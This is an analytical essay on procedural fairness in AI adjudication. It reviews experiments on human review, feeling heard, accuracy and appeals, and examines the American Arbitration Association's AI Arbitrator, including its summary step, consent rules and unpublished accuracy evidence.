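A simpler way to close the gap is to have a human approve the AI's decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. Participants rated decisions about bail, criminal sentences and arbitration. In some versions a person decided alone, in others an algorithm did, and in the rest a person had the last word after seeing what the algorithm recommended. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on the research, adds that the human judge's review was either thorough or brief.

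Involving a human eliminated the gap, even when that person barely scrutinised the AI's recommendation. This is a stronger result than algorithmic offsetting, where the AI procedure needs a hearing that the human one lacks. An arbitrator who spends three minutes on each draft award can sign twenty in an hour, while one who rereads the whole file may need a day for a single case. If parties find both equally fair, a company has little reason to pay for the slower review unless it also cares about catching errors. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

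The gap closed completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Concern about racial bias in the algorithms that courts use for bail and sentencing is a more likely explanation than distrust of judges, which should also lower the ratings of a human judge acting alone. A quick human check would do little to remove such bias. An average across all participants would hide that one group remained less convinced, and a dispute service that surveys its users could miss a similar difference.

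These experiments examined how fair the process seemed, not whether human review makes the decisions more accurate. A human arbitrator also issues every award in the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator system, but may do much more than the minimum.

Outside the courtroom, human involvement does not always make AI decisions seem fairer. In *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, Gescher (2023) asked 797 employees about three ways of combining human and AI judgement in management decisions. They did not see all three as generally fairer than full automation. This thesis studied workplaces, so it is weak evidence about courts, but it suggests that how people and software divide the work can affect how fair a decision seems.

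### Feeling heard by software

In a hearing before an AI, the software can reply to what a party says, as it did with the summary that the contractor approved. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak studied such replies in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024). They found that messages written by an AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people, and that the AI was better at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI.

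The recipients were not parties to a dispute and did not face an unfavorable ruling. Still, the finding gives designers of dispute services an incentive to hide that software wrote a reply, because the service will get more credit for a warm, accurate reply if the party thinks a person wrote it. An honest service has to label the reply as software-written and accept a smaller effect.

### An experiment on losing a vote

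Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested both an AI that listens and a display of what other people think. They were interested in "losers' consent", the losing side's willingness to accept a collective decision as legitimate. They wanted to help large groups make decisions without reducing everyone's views to a number. The AI made no decisions in their experiment, but the tools could easily be added to a system in which an AI decides.

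The 181 participants were American crowd workers selected for a balance of political views. About half first spent 45 minutes talking to a voice-based AI interviewer, which asked about their lives, jobs and views on three policies. All participants then voted on those policies: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants.

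After voting, about half the participants saw a display of other participants as small figures, positioned by how strongly the software predicted each person would support the policy. They had to open three profiles, chosen to show low, medium and high support, and could hear clips of those people describing their experiences in their own voices. On average they listened to about six minutes of audio. The remaining participants went straight from their vote to the result. Random assignment to the interview and the display produced four groups of 42 to 48 people.

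Every participant then saw a simulated group decision that went against them. Those who had voted for the $30 minimum wage saw it fail, and those who had voted against it saw it pass. The people profiled and their recordings were real, but the researchers chose which profiles each participant saw so that the display would match the result. Supporters of the minimum wage saw a group with an average predicted support of 41%, while opponents saw one with 63%.

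Fulay and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to study how people react to losing, which is when procedure matters most. Letting some participants win would have left fewer losers in an already small sample. They considered changing the predicted scores instead of selecting profiles, but they thought participants would trust the system less if a person's score did not fit what that person said.

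They report that an ethics board approved the study and that all participants gave informed consent. They do not mention a debriefing in which participants learned that the decisions had been simulated, but one may have taken place, since authors often leave such details out.

The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had neither the interview nor the display. The figures for both features together are sums of the coefficients that Fulay and colleagues report.

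| | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trusted the outcome | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willing to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The display on its own had large, highly significant effects on trust and understanding. Its effect on willingness to comply was half as large and fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06). People trusted the outcome more, but their own views on the policies were essentially unchanged, which is what a designer who needs losers to accept a verdict would hope for.

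People who saw the display agreed more strongly that they understood how the decisions were made, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. This gain is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers had fixed the result in advance and chosen the profiles to fit it. The recordings were genuine, so participants did learn something true about why people disagree over the minimum wage. They were mistaken only about the views of the group as a whole, but the decision was supposedly based on those views alone.

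Some participants suspected that the vote percentages "were not real", but one said in a follow-up interview that hearing a recording of their own voice had reassured them. This person reasonably inferred that the profiles were genuine, but that didn't establish that the percentages were real. A dispute system could mislead a party in the same way by showing her real excerpts from the evidence while leaving out those that would have changed the result.

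Fulay and colleagues did not compare their display with one that showed an unselected group, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether people would have trusted an honest display more. The experiment shows only that trust can rise a good deal when the display is skewed to fit the result.

### Heard, but no more trusting

The AI interview made people feel heard and believe they had learned more about the topics, but it had no reliable effect on trust, understanding of the decisions or willingness to comply. It raised agreement with the statement "I felt heard during this process" by about two points out of seven, while the display raised it by only a tenth of a point. The display had the larger effect on responses to a statement about whether their input had been valuable. People apparently distinguish between being listened to and having their contribution count, even though researchers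 often call both "voice".

The interview also seems to have weakened the display's effect. The display raised trust by an estimated 0.71 of a standard deviation among people who had not been interviewed but only 0.18 among those who had, a statistically significant difference. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when the decision went against them. This resembles the frustration effect, which Kleine and colleagues did not find among their workers. Talking about one's life for 45 minutes may raise expectations more than sending a number or a short message to a stranger.

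If that explanation is correct, builders cannot assume that acceptance will keep rising as they add popular features. The group that felt most heard did not trust the outcome most. A builder who measures only whether users feel heard could therefore combine the interview with the display and lose some of the trust that the display alone would have produced.

Participants' comments suggest that feeling heard also depends on what happens afterwards. Some interviewees doubted that anyone had looked at their profiles. Fulay and colleagues consider showing people how many others have viewed their contribution, but worry that this would encourage them to perform for an audience, as on social media. Another participant said that if a vote went the right way, the others must have listened, but if it failed, they had not. The loser of a dispute would reason this way and conclude that no one had listened,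 however attentive the interviewer had been.

The experiment has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It was small and could not separate the effects of the display's parts, so the result might come from the voices, the biographies or the picture of where everyone stood. The three questions about feeling heard did not fit together well as a single scale. The comparison group saw only a vote and a result, which the researchers admit was a particularly bare process. Participants also did not have to live with the decision. They only said whether they would comply with an imaginary minimum wage, whereas the contractor would have to give up $40,000.

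A legal dispute also involves far fewer people. The nearest equivalent to the display would be letting the contractor hear the property owner explain in his own voice why he refused to pay. That might make him seem more reasonable to her, as the display did for people with opposing views on the policies. It might equally enrage her because, unlike the strangers in the experiment, he owes her money if she is right.

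### When added features do not help

Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None made the decisions seem fairer than having no appeal, and none improved users' sense of accountability, trustworthiness or control. By contrast, students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment valued having a say even after the decision had been made.

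The content of the users' appeals may explain the difference. They objected to the particular decision, but also to the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. The students did not dispute the experimenter's right to set them a goal. A chance to speak may do little for people who object to the decider's role, and some parties to AI adjudication will object to it, particularly if a contract they never read requires them to use it.

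The outcome limits how much any of these features can do. In an online experiment with 929 participants, the psychologist Pfeuffer varied how transparent an AI system was when it allocated resources and whether the result favoured the participant. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of whether people found the system fair, trusted it, accepted it and intended to use it. Esaiasson and colleagues found the same for government decisions. A company that runs an AI adjudicator can exploit this by surveying winners and losers together, because the winners will raise its fairness scores even if the losers thought their hearing was unfair.

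## Whether acceptance depends on how accurate the verdicts are

A company that wants losing parties to accept its verdicts can make the verdicts more accurate or make the procedure more agreeable. The second option would be less worrying if an agreeable procedure did little to increase acceptance once people knew the system was often wrong. Few experiments on fair procedures can test this, because researchers usually hold accuracy fixed or don't mention it.

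### Hiring systems with stated error rates

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied accuracy and procedure independently. They recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work and asked each to choose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems, shown side by side in a table. Each system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among the rest, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The table also stated whether applicants would get an explanation, whether they could ask for a human evaluation from the start, whether a human would re-examine a rejection on appeal, and whether the system had an independent bias audit. The researchers set each feature at random so they could estimate how much each one changed the chance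 that a respondent would choose a system.

The design separates two reasons for wanting an appeal. Applicants who want one because it can reverse a mistake should want it more when the system makes more mistakes. If they want it because it shows that they count, as Lind and Tyler's account of voice would suggest, the error rate need not affect how much they want it.

| Change to the system | Increase in the probability that a respondent chose it |
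|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human involved, instead of the AI alone | 0.272 |
| Appeal to a human after a rejection | 0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

An appeal was worth no more in a system with 30% errors than in one with 10%. The estimated change was 0.001, with a 90% confidence interval from -0.020 to 0.022. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than 0.05 as negligible. The whole interval is within that limit, so the result is evidence that the value barely changed, not just a failure to detect a change. The same was true of the explanation, the audit and the option of a human from the start.

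If respondents wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued them more in less accurate systems. Their other choices suggest how much more, since each percentage point off the error rate raised a system's chances of being chosen by about 0.014. By that measure, an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection should be worth about 0.14 in a system with 10% errors and about 0.43 in one with 30%. Respondents valued the appeal at 0.150 at the lower error rate, so error correction could account for all of its value there. They valued it about the same at the higher rate, which is roughly a third of what a perfect appeal should have been worth to them.

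That rules out the simplest version of the error-correction account, but it does not show that people value appeals as a sign of respect. The table gave no information about how well the appeals worked. Wang and colleagues suggest that respondents may have doubted whether an appeal would help in a system that made so many mistakes, or may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. If the second suggestion is right, a company could improve its reputation for accuracy just by adding an appeal button. Alternatively, people comparing two columns of features may count the points in each one's favour without working out how the features would combine.

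One comparison supports this last explanation. Respondents slightly preferred a human who received the AI's suggestions to one who chose among applicants the AI had already screened. Only the first sees the applications the AI would reject, so the preference should have grown as wrongful rejections became more common. It stayed the same, which suggests that respondents did not think through who would catch the errors.

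Human involvement was the only feature whose value seemed to change with the error rate. It was worth 0.285 at 10% errors, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The drop at 30% conflicts with the error-correction account, but it was not statistically significant in an alternative model, and Wang and colleagues do not interpret it.

Respondents cared about accuracy. They chose systems with a 10% error rate 64% of the time and systems with a 30% error rate only 36% of the time, and no other change mattered more. Having a human decide mattered about as much. On these averages, a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and involves a human is roughly as attractive as one that wrongly rejects 10% and leaves the decision to the AI. Wang and colleagues caution that these averages don't show how any individual would trade one feature for another.

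The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents could not refuse both systems. The sample came from an online panel that does not represent job seekers in general. No feature required time or effort from respondents, whereas a real appeal requires both and may fail.

Nobody in the study was actually rejected, so the results concern which system people would prefer to face. Accuracy may matter less to people once they have received a verdict, since Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people then judge a procedure by how it treated them.

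Willingness to use a system is also a poor guide to whether people think it has the right to decide. Wang and colleagues found that, on five-point scales, respondents' intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted that employers had this right but still intended to apply. Someone who needs a job, or whose contract sends every dispute to one arbitration service, may have little choice.

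### Accuracy against explanations and human deciders

The value of an appeal changes little with accuracy, and a study of explanations found a similar pattern. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 261 Americans how important it was for an AI to be explainable when it was right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The AI systems performed tasks such as reviewing insurance claims and allocating vaccines. Average ratings were at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy. They fell slightly as accuracy rose, so people may want explanations partly as a protection against errors.

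In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, Nussberger and colleagues asked people to trade explainability against accuracy, using a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI with no accuracy. On average, participants favoured accuracy, slightly more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Their average response was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, which is a modest preference given that one end of the slider was an AI that was "not at all accurate". Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that even this preference may be inflated, because their definition of accuracy drew attention to mistakes.

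People who have longer to think do not always put accuracy first. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in other settings they valued explainability as much or more. One reason they gave was that an explanation helps people improve their prospects. For example, a contractor who learns that she lost because she had no written order can insist on one next time. She could not learn this from an accurate verdict without reasons. Thirty-six people are too few to represent public opinion, but their reason applies well to disputes.

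Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested whether good results can overcome a preference for human deciders. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of deciders who ruled on either pretrial release or bank loans. In the bail version, respondents saw how often each decider mistakenly released defendants who went on to commit crimes, and how often it wrongly jailed white and minority defendants. Some respondents chose between a human and an algorithm, and the researchers drew both sets of figures at random from the same ranges.

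With performance equal on average, respondents chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. In the bail version, an algorithm could offset this preference with a crime rate 8 points lower than the human's. These gaps are much smaller than the 27 points that human involvement was worth in the hiring experiment. The tasks and figures differ, and so does the respondents' position. Job seekers imagined a system judging them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents compared deciders who would judge other people. People may care more about human involvement when their own case is at stake.

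Respondents who saw the figures did not judge by them alone. They rated the human deciders' performance higher even though it was no better. Those who already believed that humans make better bail decisions in the real world chose the human 63% of the time, and those who believed that algorithms do chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Publishing good accuracy figures should therefore help a builder, but some sceptics will discount them.

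People's stated priorities can also differ from their choices. When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about priorities in bail decisions, 26% of respondents put fairness between racial groups first and 20% put a low rate of wrongful detention first. In their choices, the same people gave the gap between groups the least weight of all. They valued closing a gap of 20 percentage points only as much as cutting both groups' rates of wrongful detention by 3 points. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that support for algorithms designed to have an equal impact on different groups fell sharply as those algorithms became less accurate than the alternative. So a dispute service that only asks its users whether they value a hearing or an explanation will learn little about how many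 errors they would tolerate to get one.

### A small amount of control

People will also use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can change its answers, even when the change is trivial. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

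In one experiment with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they had to take its forecasts as they were. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, and 68% did with a limit of 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce a typical error of 17.5, and participants with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but care much less about how much they get.

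This control made participants' forecasts more accurate because it led more of them to use the model, which forecast better than they did. A feature that adds almost nothing to a system's accuracy can still benefit people if it persuades them to rely on a system better than their own judgement. But participants responded to the control before they had seen how the model performed, so it might also have drawn them to a model that forecast worse than they did, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not offer them.

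In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), greater control had the opposite effect on accuracy. Sele and Chugunova gave the same forecasting task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants chose between estimates from the statistical model and from another person, knowing the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely.

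The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the model's estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points. Participants who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41), but their average error was larger (18.0 percentiles, against 17.4).

The reviewers changed 63% of the estimates, but they did not focus on the worst mistakes, which human reviewers are supposed to catch. They changed 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did change an estimate with a large error, they moved it less (by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for those with smaller errors).

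The loss of accuracy was small, about 3%. Sele and Chugunova note that their participants were not experts and had no information that the model lacked. An experienced arbitrator with the whole file might improve on a draft award, but the draft might also sway her. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect advice from a supposed AI affected people's judgements in simulated criminal cases. Even a brief human review can make an AI judge seem as fair as a human one, so a company may gain acceptance by adding a reviewer who does not improve the verdicts, or makes them slightly worse.

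### Two invented tribunals

Most parties to a dispute accept or challenge a single verdict without ever seeing an error rate. A company could then be tempted to judge how good its verdicts are by the number of challenges.

In an invented example, two tribunals each hear 1,000 cases, and an appeal always corrects a wrong verdict. Tribunal A decides 90% of cases correctly, and its losers appeal 40% of the wrong verdicts and 20% of the right ones. Tribunal B decides 80% correctly but feels fairer, so its losers appeal 10% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones.

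| | Tribunal A | Tribunal B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 900 | 800 |
| Wrong verdicts | 100 | 200 |
| Appeals against right verdicts | 180 | 40 |
| Appeals against wrong verdicts | 40 | 20 |
| Total appeals | 220 | 60 |
| Errors left standing | 60 | 180 |

Tribunal B leaves three times as many errors in place as Tribunal A, yet it could report that 94% of its verdicts go unchallenged, compared with 78% at A, and that appeals overturn only 20 of its verdicts, compared with 40 of A's. An outsider might notice a problem only from the success rate of appeals, which is 33% at B and 18% at A. But B could present this difference as proof that its losing parties appeal only when they have good reason.

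Half of the gap in remaining errors comes from B's worse verdicts and half from its losers appealing less often. If B's losers had appealed as often as A's, they would have challenged 80 of its 200 wrong verdicts and left 120 standing. B's more pleasant procedure accounts for the other 60 wrong verdicts left standing. It also prevents some pointless appeals, since 180 of A's 220 appeals fail and waste both sides' time and money. But the people harmed by B's lower appeal rate are those who should have won.

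Real appeals do not correct every error. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports a survey of people who sit on school admission appeal panels, most of whom said that panels often decide unanimously, but not always. Two panels could therefore reach different results in similar cases. But even if Tribunal A's appeals corrected nothing, A would be left with 100 errors, compared with 180 at Tribunal B with perfect appeals. If A's appeals corrected every wrong verdict they heard, they would also have to overturn 120 of the 180 right verdicts they heard for A to do as badly as B.

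The example also assumes that losers appeal wrong verdicts twice as often as right ones at both tribunals. In practice, the decision to appeal depends on more than error. *Fairness Drift* (2026) found that in property-tax assessments, both the use of appeals and the reductions owners win rise steeply with the value of the property. Someone with an expensive house has more tax to save and can more easily pay for help. If the same holds in arbitration, the unchallenged verdicts will include many in small claims whose losers could not afford to appeal, even when the verdict was wrong.

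*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which deals with online content moderation, says that appeal records are too biased to estimate the quality of decisions but can refute claims about it. If few people appeal, the number of reversals understates the number of errors, so it serves as a minimum. Tribunal B's 20 reversals would disprove a claim of 99% accuracy, which allows only ten errors in 1,000 cases, but not a claim of 98%, although B's true accuracy is 80%.

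Even this limited use assumes that a reversal means the first decision was wrong, which is not always true. The panel members in *School Choice with Appeals* listed recent changes in a family's circumstances among the reasons an appeal may succeed. A child can win on that ground even if the school's original decision was right at the time.

### The likelihood ratio of acceptance

How much acceptance reveals about a verdict depends on a single ratio:

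P(accept | right) / P(accept | wrong)

A loser's acceptance is evidence that a verdict is correct only to the extent that she is more likely to accept a right verdict than a wrong one. The ratio of these two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. If the ratio were below 1, acceptance would count against the verdict. This could happen if a system were more persuasive when it was wrong than when it was right.

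At Tribunal A, losers accept 80% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.33. At Tribunal B, they accept 95% and 90%, a ratio of 1.06. Multiplying the odds that a verdict is right by this ratio gives the odds that it is right once the loser has accepted it. A's odds rise from 9:1 to 12:1, so 92.3% of its accepted verdicts are right, compared with 90% of all its verdicts. B's odds rise from 4:1 to about 4.2:1, so the share rises only from 80% to 80.9%. Losers accept nearly all of B's verdicts, right or wrong, so their acceptance is almost worthless as evidence that a verdict is right.

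High acceptance tends to push the ratio towards 1. If losers accept 90% of wrong verdicts, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11, even if they accept every right one. Appeals also cannot correct all of a tribunal's errors when there are more errors than appeals. Even if all 60 of B's appeals had been against wrong verdicts, another 140 wrong verdicts would have gone unchallenged.

Calculating the ratio requires knowing which verdicts were wrong, so acceptance figures alone are not enough. The ratio also depends on whether people can tell a system's right verdicts from its wrong ones, but the experiments on hiring, bail and explanations show only that people prefer a system with a lower stated error rate. Suppose everyone accepted Tribunal A's verdicts because they knew it was right 90% of the time. They would have good grounds for doing so, but they might accept the wrong verdicts just as readily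 as the right ones. Their acceptance would then give no evidence that a particular verdict was right beyond the 90% accuracy rate they already knew.

A losing party can tell whether a verdict is accurate only if she has information about her case that the verdict might contradict, like the participants in Skitka's experiments who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence. A contractor is in a similar position if the award states that no written order exists and identifies the emails the system searched. She can then look for the order and appeal if she finds it. If she doesn't, she has a better reason to accept the award than a polite summary of her claim could give her.

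Suppose Tribunal B started giving reasons of this kind, and its losers then appealed 50% of wrong verdicts and still appealed 5% of right ones. The ratio would rise from 1.06 to 1.9, and the errors left standing would fall from 180 to 100. But appeals would rise from 60 to 140, and acceptance would drop from 94% to 86%. A company that tracked only acceptance would conclude that the change had made its service worse.

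## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The summary step in the contractor's case comes from the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator. The association hopes the service will both improve awards and make losing parties more willing to accept them, but so far it has published figures only for the time and money the service saves.

### From filing to award

Both parties must agree to use the service; otherwise the association handles their dispute in the traditional way. According to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, the claimant pays $2,500, which covers administration and the human arbitrator's fee. The respondent has ten business days to answer and can add a counterclaim for another $2,500. Each side then files its arguments, evidence and legal authorities in writing. Witnesses do not appear, but the system can read written testimony.

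About twenty AI agents, programs that each do one part of the job, work through these files. The association built them with the consultancy McKinsey. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Each party first checks a summary of its own claims, exhibits and legal arguments, a step that Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, described in The Verge's interview *The surprising case for AI judges* (February 2026). A party can object that the agents missed a claim or that an exhibit supports a second claim, and the agents revise the summary until the party is satisfied. Later the parties receive summaries of the whole case, with the key issues and a timeline, and can comment on them for the human arbitrator.

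After that, the parties see nothing until the award. The arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the key issues, the system analyses each issue, and the arbitrator comments on the analyses. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite before signing. The American Arbitration Association confirms on its service page that the parties do not see the analyses or the draft.

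### Why the association wants parties to feel heard

McCormack had expected AI to make arbitration faster and cheaper, but she told The Verge that she had at first undervalued its ability to make people feel heard. On the American Arbitration Association podcast, she cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's surprise at how well language models make people feel understood, and she connected his remark to research on procedural fairness. As she told The Verge, trainers used to remind judges that even losing parties can come to trust an institution if they feel heard and understand what happened.

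The American Arbitration Association uses the same argument to promote the service. Its *MAICON 2025 Highlights* lists "outcome acceptance" among the benefits of restating parties' claims to them.

McCormack is right about the direction of the research but too confident about its strength. In an experiment by Kleine and colleagues, having a say raised acceptance only modestly. In another by Fulay and colleagues, the people who felt most heard were not the ones who trusted the outcome most.

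She also argues that courts should care about trust because litigants may later be witnesses or jurors. A private service also has a commercial reason, since satisfied parties may name it in their next contract. That benefits everyone if its awards are good, but if they are poor, trust brings more disputes to a poor decider.

Mystal (2026), writing about AI judges in general in *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?*, doubts that software can make people feel heard at all. The evidence favours McCormack on this point, since Chen and colleagues found that an algorithm's decision seemed fairer when the algorithm held a hearing. But Mystal also objects that making people feel they got justice doesn't mean they got it, and experiments on feelings cannot answer that objection.

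### What the summary can and cannot correct

The summary step has a good justification unrelated to acceptance, because a summary that the party has checked makes it less likely that an issue will be ignored. McCormack reviewed about 2,000 applications a year on the Michigan Supreme Court, and in many of them the lower appeal court had ignored one of the issues. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* describes the parties as the "first level of human oversight".

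However, the party checks the summary against what she meant to say, and the agents stop revising when she is satisfied. If she wrongly claims that an email contains a written order, a faithful summary will repeat the error, so someone still has to check the email itself. The interviewer, Nilay Patel, objected that AI systems are "tuned to please you", and revising until the party is satisfied does nothing to counter that tendency.

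The later summaries can improve accuracy more because they cover the whole dispute. If the timeline left out an email in which the owner ordered the drainage work, the contractor could point out the omission. But she could not correct an error that first appeared in the legal analysis, such as a misreading of the clause on written orders, because she would never see that analysis.

The summaries could still reassure her. The association's system collects the parties' corrections, so the association could find out and report how often a correction changed the result. That would show how much the step contributes to accuracy. If corrections rarely changed the result, perhaps because the first summaries were nearly always right, the step would mainly reassure people.

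Showing both parties the draft award would catch more mistakes. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the drafts cite the record, so a party could look up each reference. The losing side might argue the whole case again, which would use up the time the service is meant to save. The association could reduce this problem by accepting only factual corrections that cite a specific exhibit.

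### The prediction of fewer appeals

Zach Abramowitz, who co-hosts the podcast but does not work for the association, predicted that parties would appeal a smaller share of AI-led awards than of human ones. McCormack said in the same episode that "the proof is going to be when people use it and they are satisfied". She expected them to be satisfied because the system would have understood their claims and they would see a reasoned decision. She was treating satisfaction as evidence of quality, an argument Tribunal B could also have made.

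A low rate of challenges would be even weaker evidence that people accept the decisions of an arbitration service than that they accept those of a court. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explained in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that US federal law lets courts overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded his powers, committed misconduct or showed bias, and that courts generally cannot examine his reasoning. Horton doubts that even a citation invented by the AI would be enough on its own to overturn an award. If the contractor found the missing order the day after losing, she would probably have no ground for a challenge, so she might leave the award alone while knowing it was wrong.

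The service's users also differ from other litigants. They have agreed with their opponents on how to settle the matter, and their disputes are small and depend on documents. They might bring fewer challenges even if a human decided their cases, so a fair test of Abramowitz's prediction would compare their cases with similar ones decided by human arbitrators.

Low appeal rates already serve as a selling point elsewhere. Mystal cites reports that litigants in China accept 98% of AI judges' rulings without appeal. If 5% of those rulings were wrong, three in five errors would stand even if every appeal corrected one.

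### The public evidence on accuracy

The association let John Choi, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, test the system. McCormack said in the December 2025 podcast that his white paper was coming. In February she told The Verge that he had compared the system with a human baseline and that the results were "excellent", but she gave no figures and said the paper was not quite ready.

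The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future*, from December 2025, mentions that the system's outcomes are monitored against those of experienced arbitrators, but it does not give a rate of agreement. The association's June 2026 overview, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, also gives no rate and does not mention Choi's study. The current service page lists five industry prizes but no accuracy figure.

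"Excellent" could mean several things. If Choi counted how often the system reached the same result as the original arbitrator in old cases, readers would also need to know how often two arbitrators agree. If two arbitrators who read the same file agree 80% of the time, a system that matches one of them 80% of the time would be performing like another arbitrator. A 95% match would be suspicious, because the system might have seen the arbitrator's award during training. Someone would also have to examine the disagreements and work out whether the system or the arbitrator was right. Choi may have done all this, but outsiders can't check unless the work is published.

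Practitioners have also asked about the training data. In a comment on the site of ACR-GNY, a New York association of dispute-resolution practitioners, Nancy Greenwald pointed out that awards are confidential and rarely contain detailed findings of fact. An article on the legal site Best Lawyers asks which cases the association used and who won them. This matters because a system can learn a misleading pattern even from correct awards. If subcontractors in the old cases usually lost because they kept poor records, the system might predict that subcontractors will lose, even those whose records are complete.

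The association's figures for speed and cost are also weakly supported. In October 2025, before the launch, it reported that cases in early testing had finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Its service page now gives almost the same numbers as "early results". It also told Bloomberg Government that the service can shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. The two claims may measure different things, but neither can rest on a record of completed cases. The system had one case in February 2026. *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had issued no awards as of March, and the association's June overview gives no count.

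No party had lost a case before the AI Arbitrator when McCormack and Abramowitz made their forecasts, and none had by March 2026. There was therefore no evidence from real disputes that its awards were right or that losers would accept them.

The association has since studied trust among a different group, arbitration professionals, with the legal research company Jus Mundi. Its September press release, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), reports that professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Using AI may build trust, as the title suggests, or people who already trusted it may have been quicker to start using it. In either case, professionals' trust in AI doesn't measure how often an award is correct.

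### Consent

The association's main answer to people who distrust the service is that nobody has to use it. This is a strong answer for two building firms of similar size. But Quinn Emanuel cites the need for mutual consent as one reason for the lack of awards.

McCormack expects cases to arrive once firms start naming AI arbitration in their contracts. The parties will then consent before they have a dispute, when they have little reason to think about how the system would handle one. The association expects to eventually extend the service to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government. Job applicants and customers can seldom negotiate an arbitration clause. A builder who dislikes an award can insist on a different arbitrator in his next contract, but in Patel's example, someone whose refrigerator explodes cannot renegotiate the manufacturer's terms when she buys another.

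McCormack replied that the association takes consumer cases only from businesses whose clauses meet its due-process rules. She also said that people without lawyers often do badly in court because judges dismiss their cases over procedural mistakes, and that they are more likely to get a hearing in arbitration. Congress, she added, could change the law if it wanted to keep consumer disputes out of arbitration. These are reasonable points about access, and the greater chance of a hearing may matter a great deal to someone with a small claim and no lawyer. But such a person still wouldn't know how often the system would misread her documents, and she needs that information more than the builder does because she can't take her next dispute elsewhere.

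Frank Rossi, the association's chief operating officer, said in the podcast that parties may eventually agree to accept the system's decision without a human arbitrator, and that the decision should be enforceable because they opted in. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforceability would be questionable unless a human signs off on the award.

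### How much the human arbitrator does

The human arbitrator is central to the association's argument for its AI system. The association wrote in its June overview that human judgment "gives the process legitimacy". In its October 2025 answers, it makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any mistakes, and promises that an experienced, specially trained arbitrator will check every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness.

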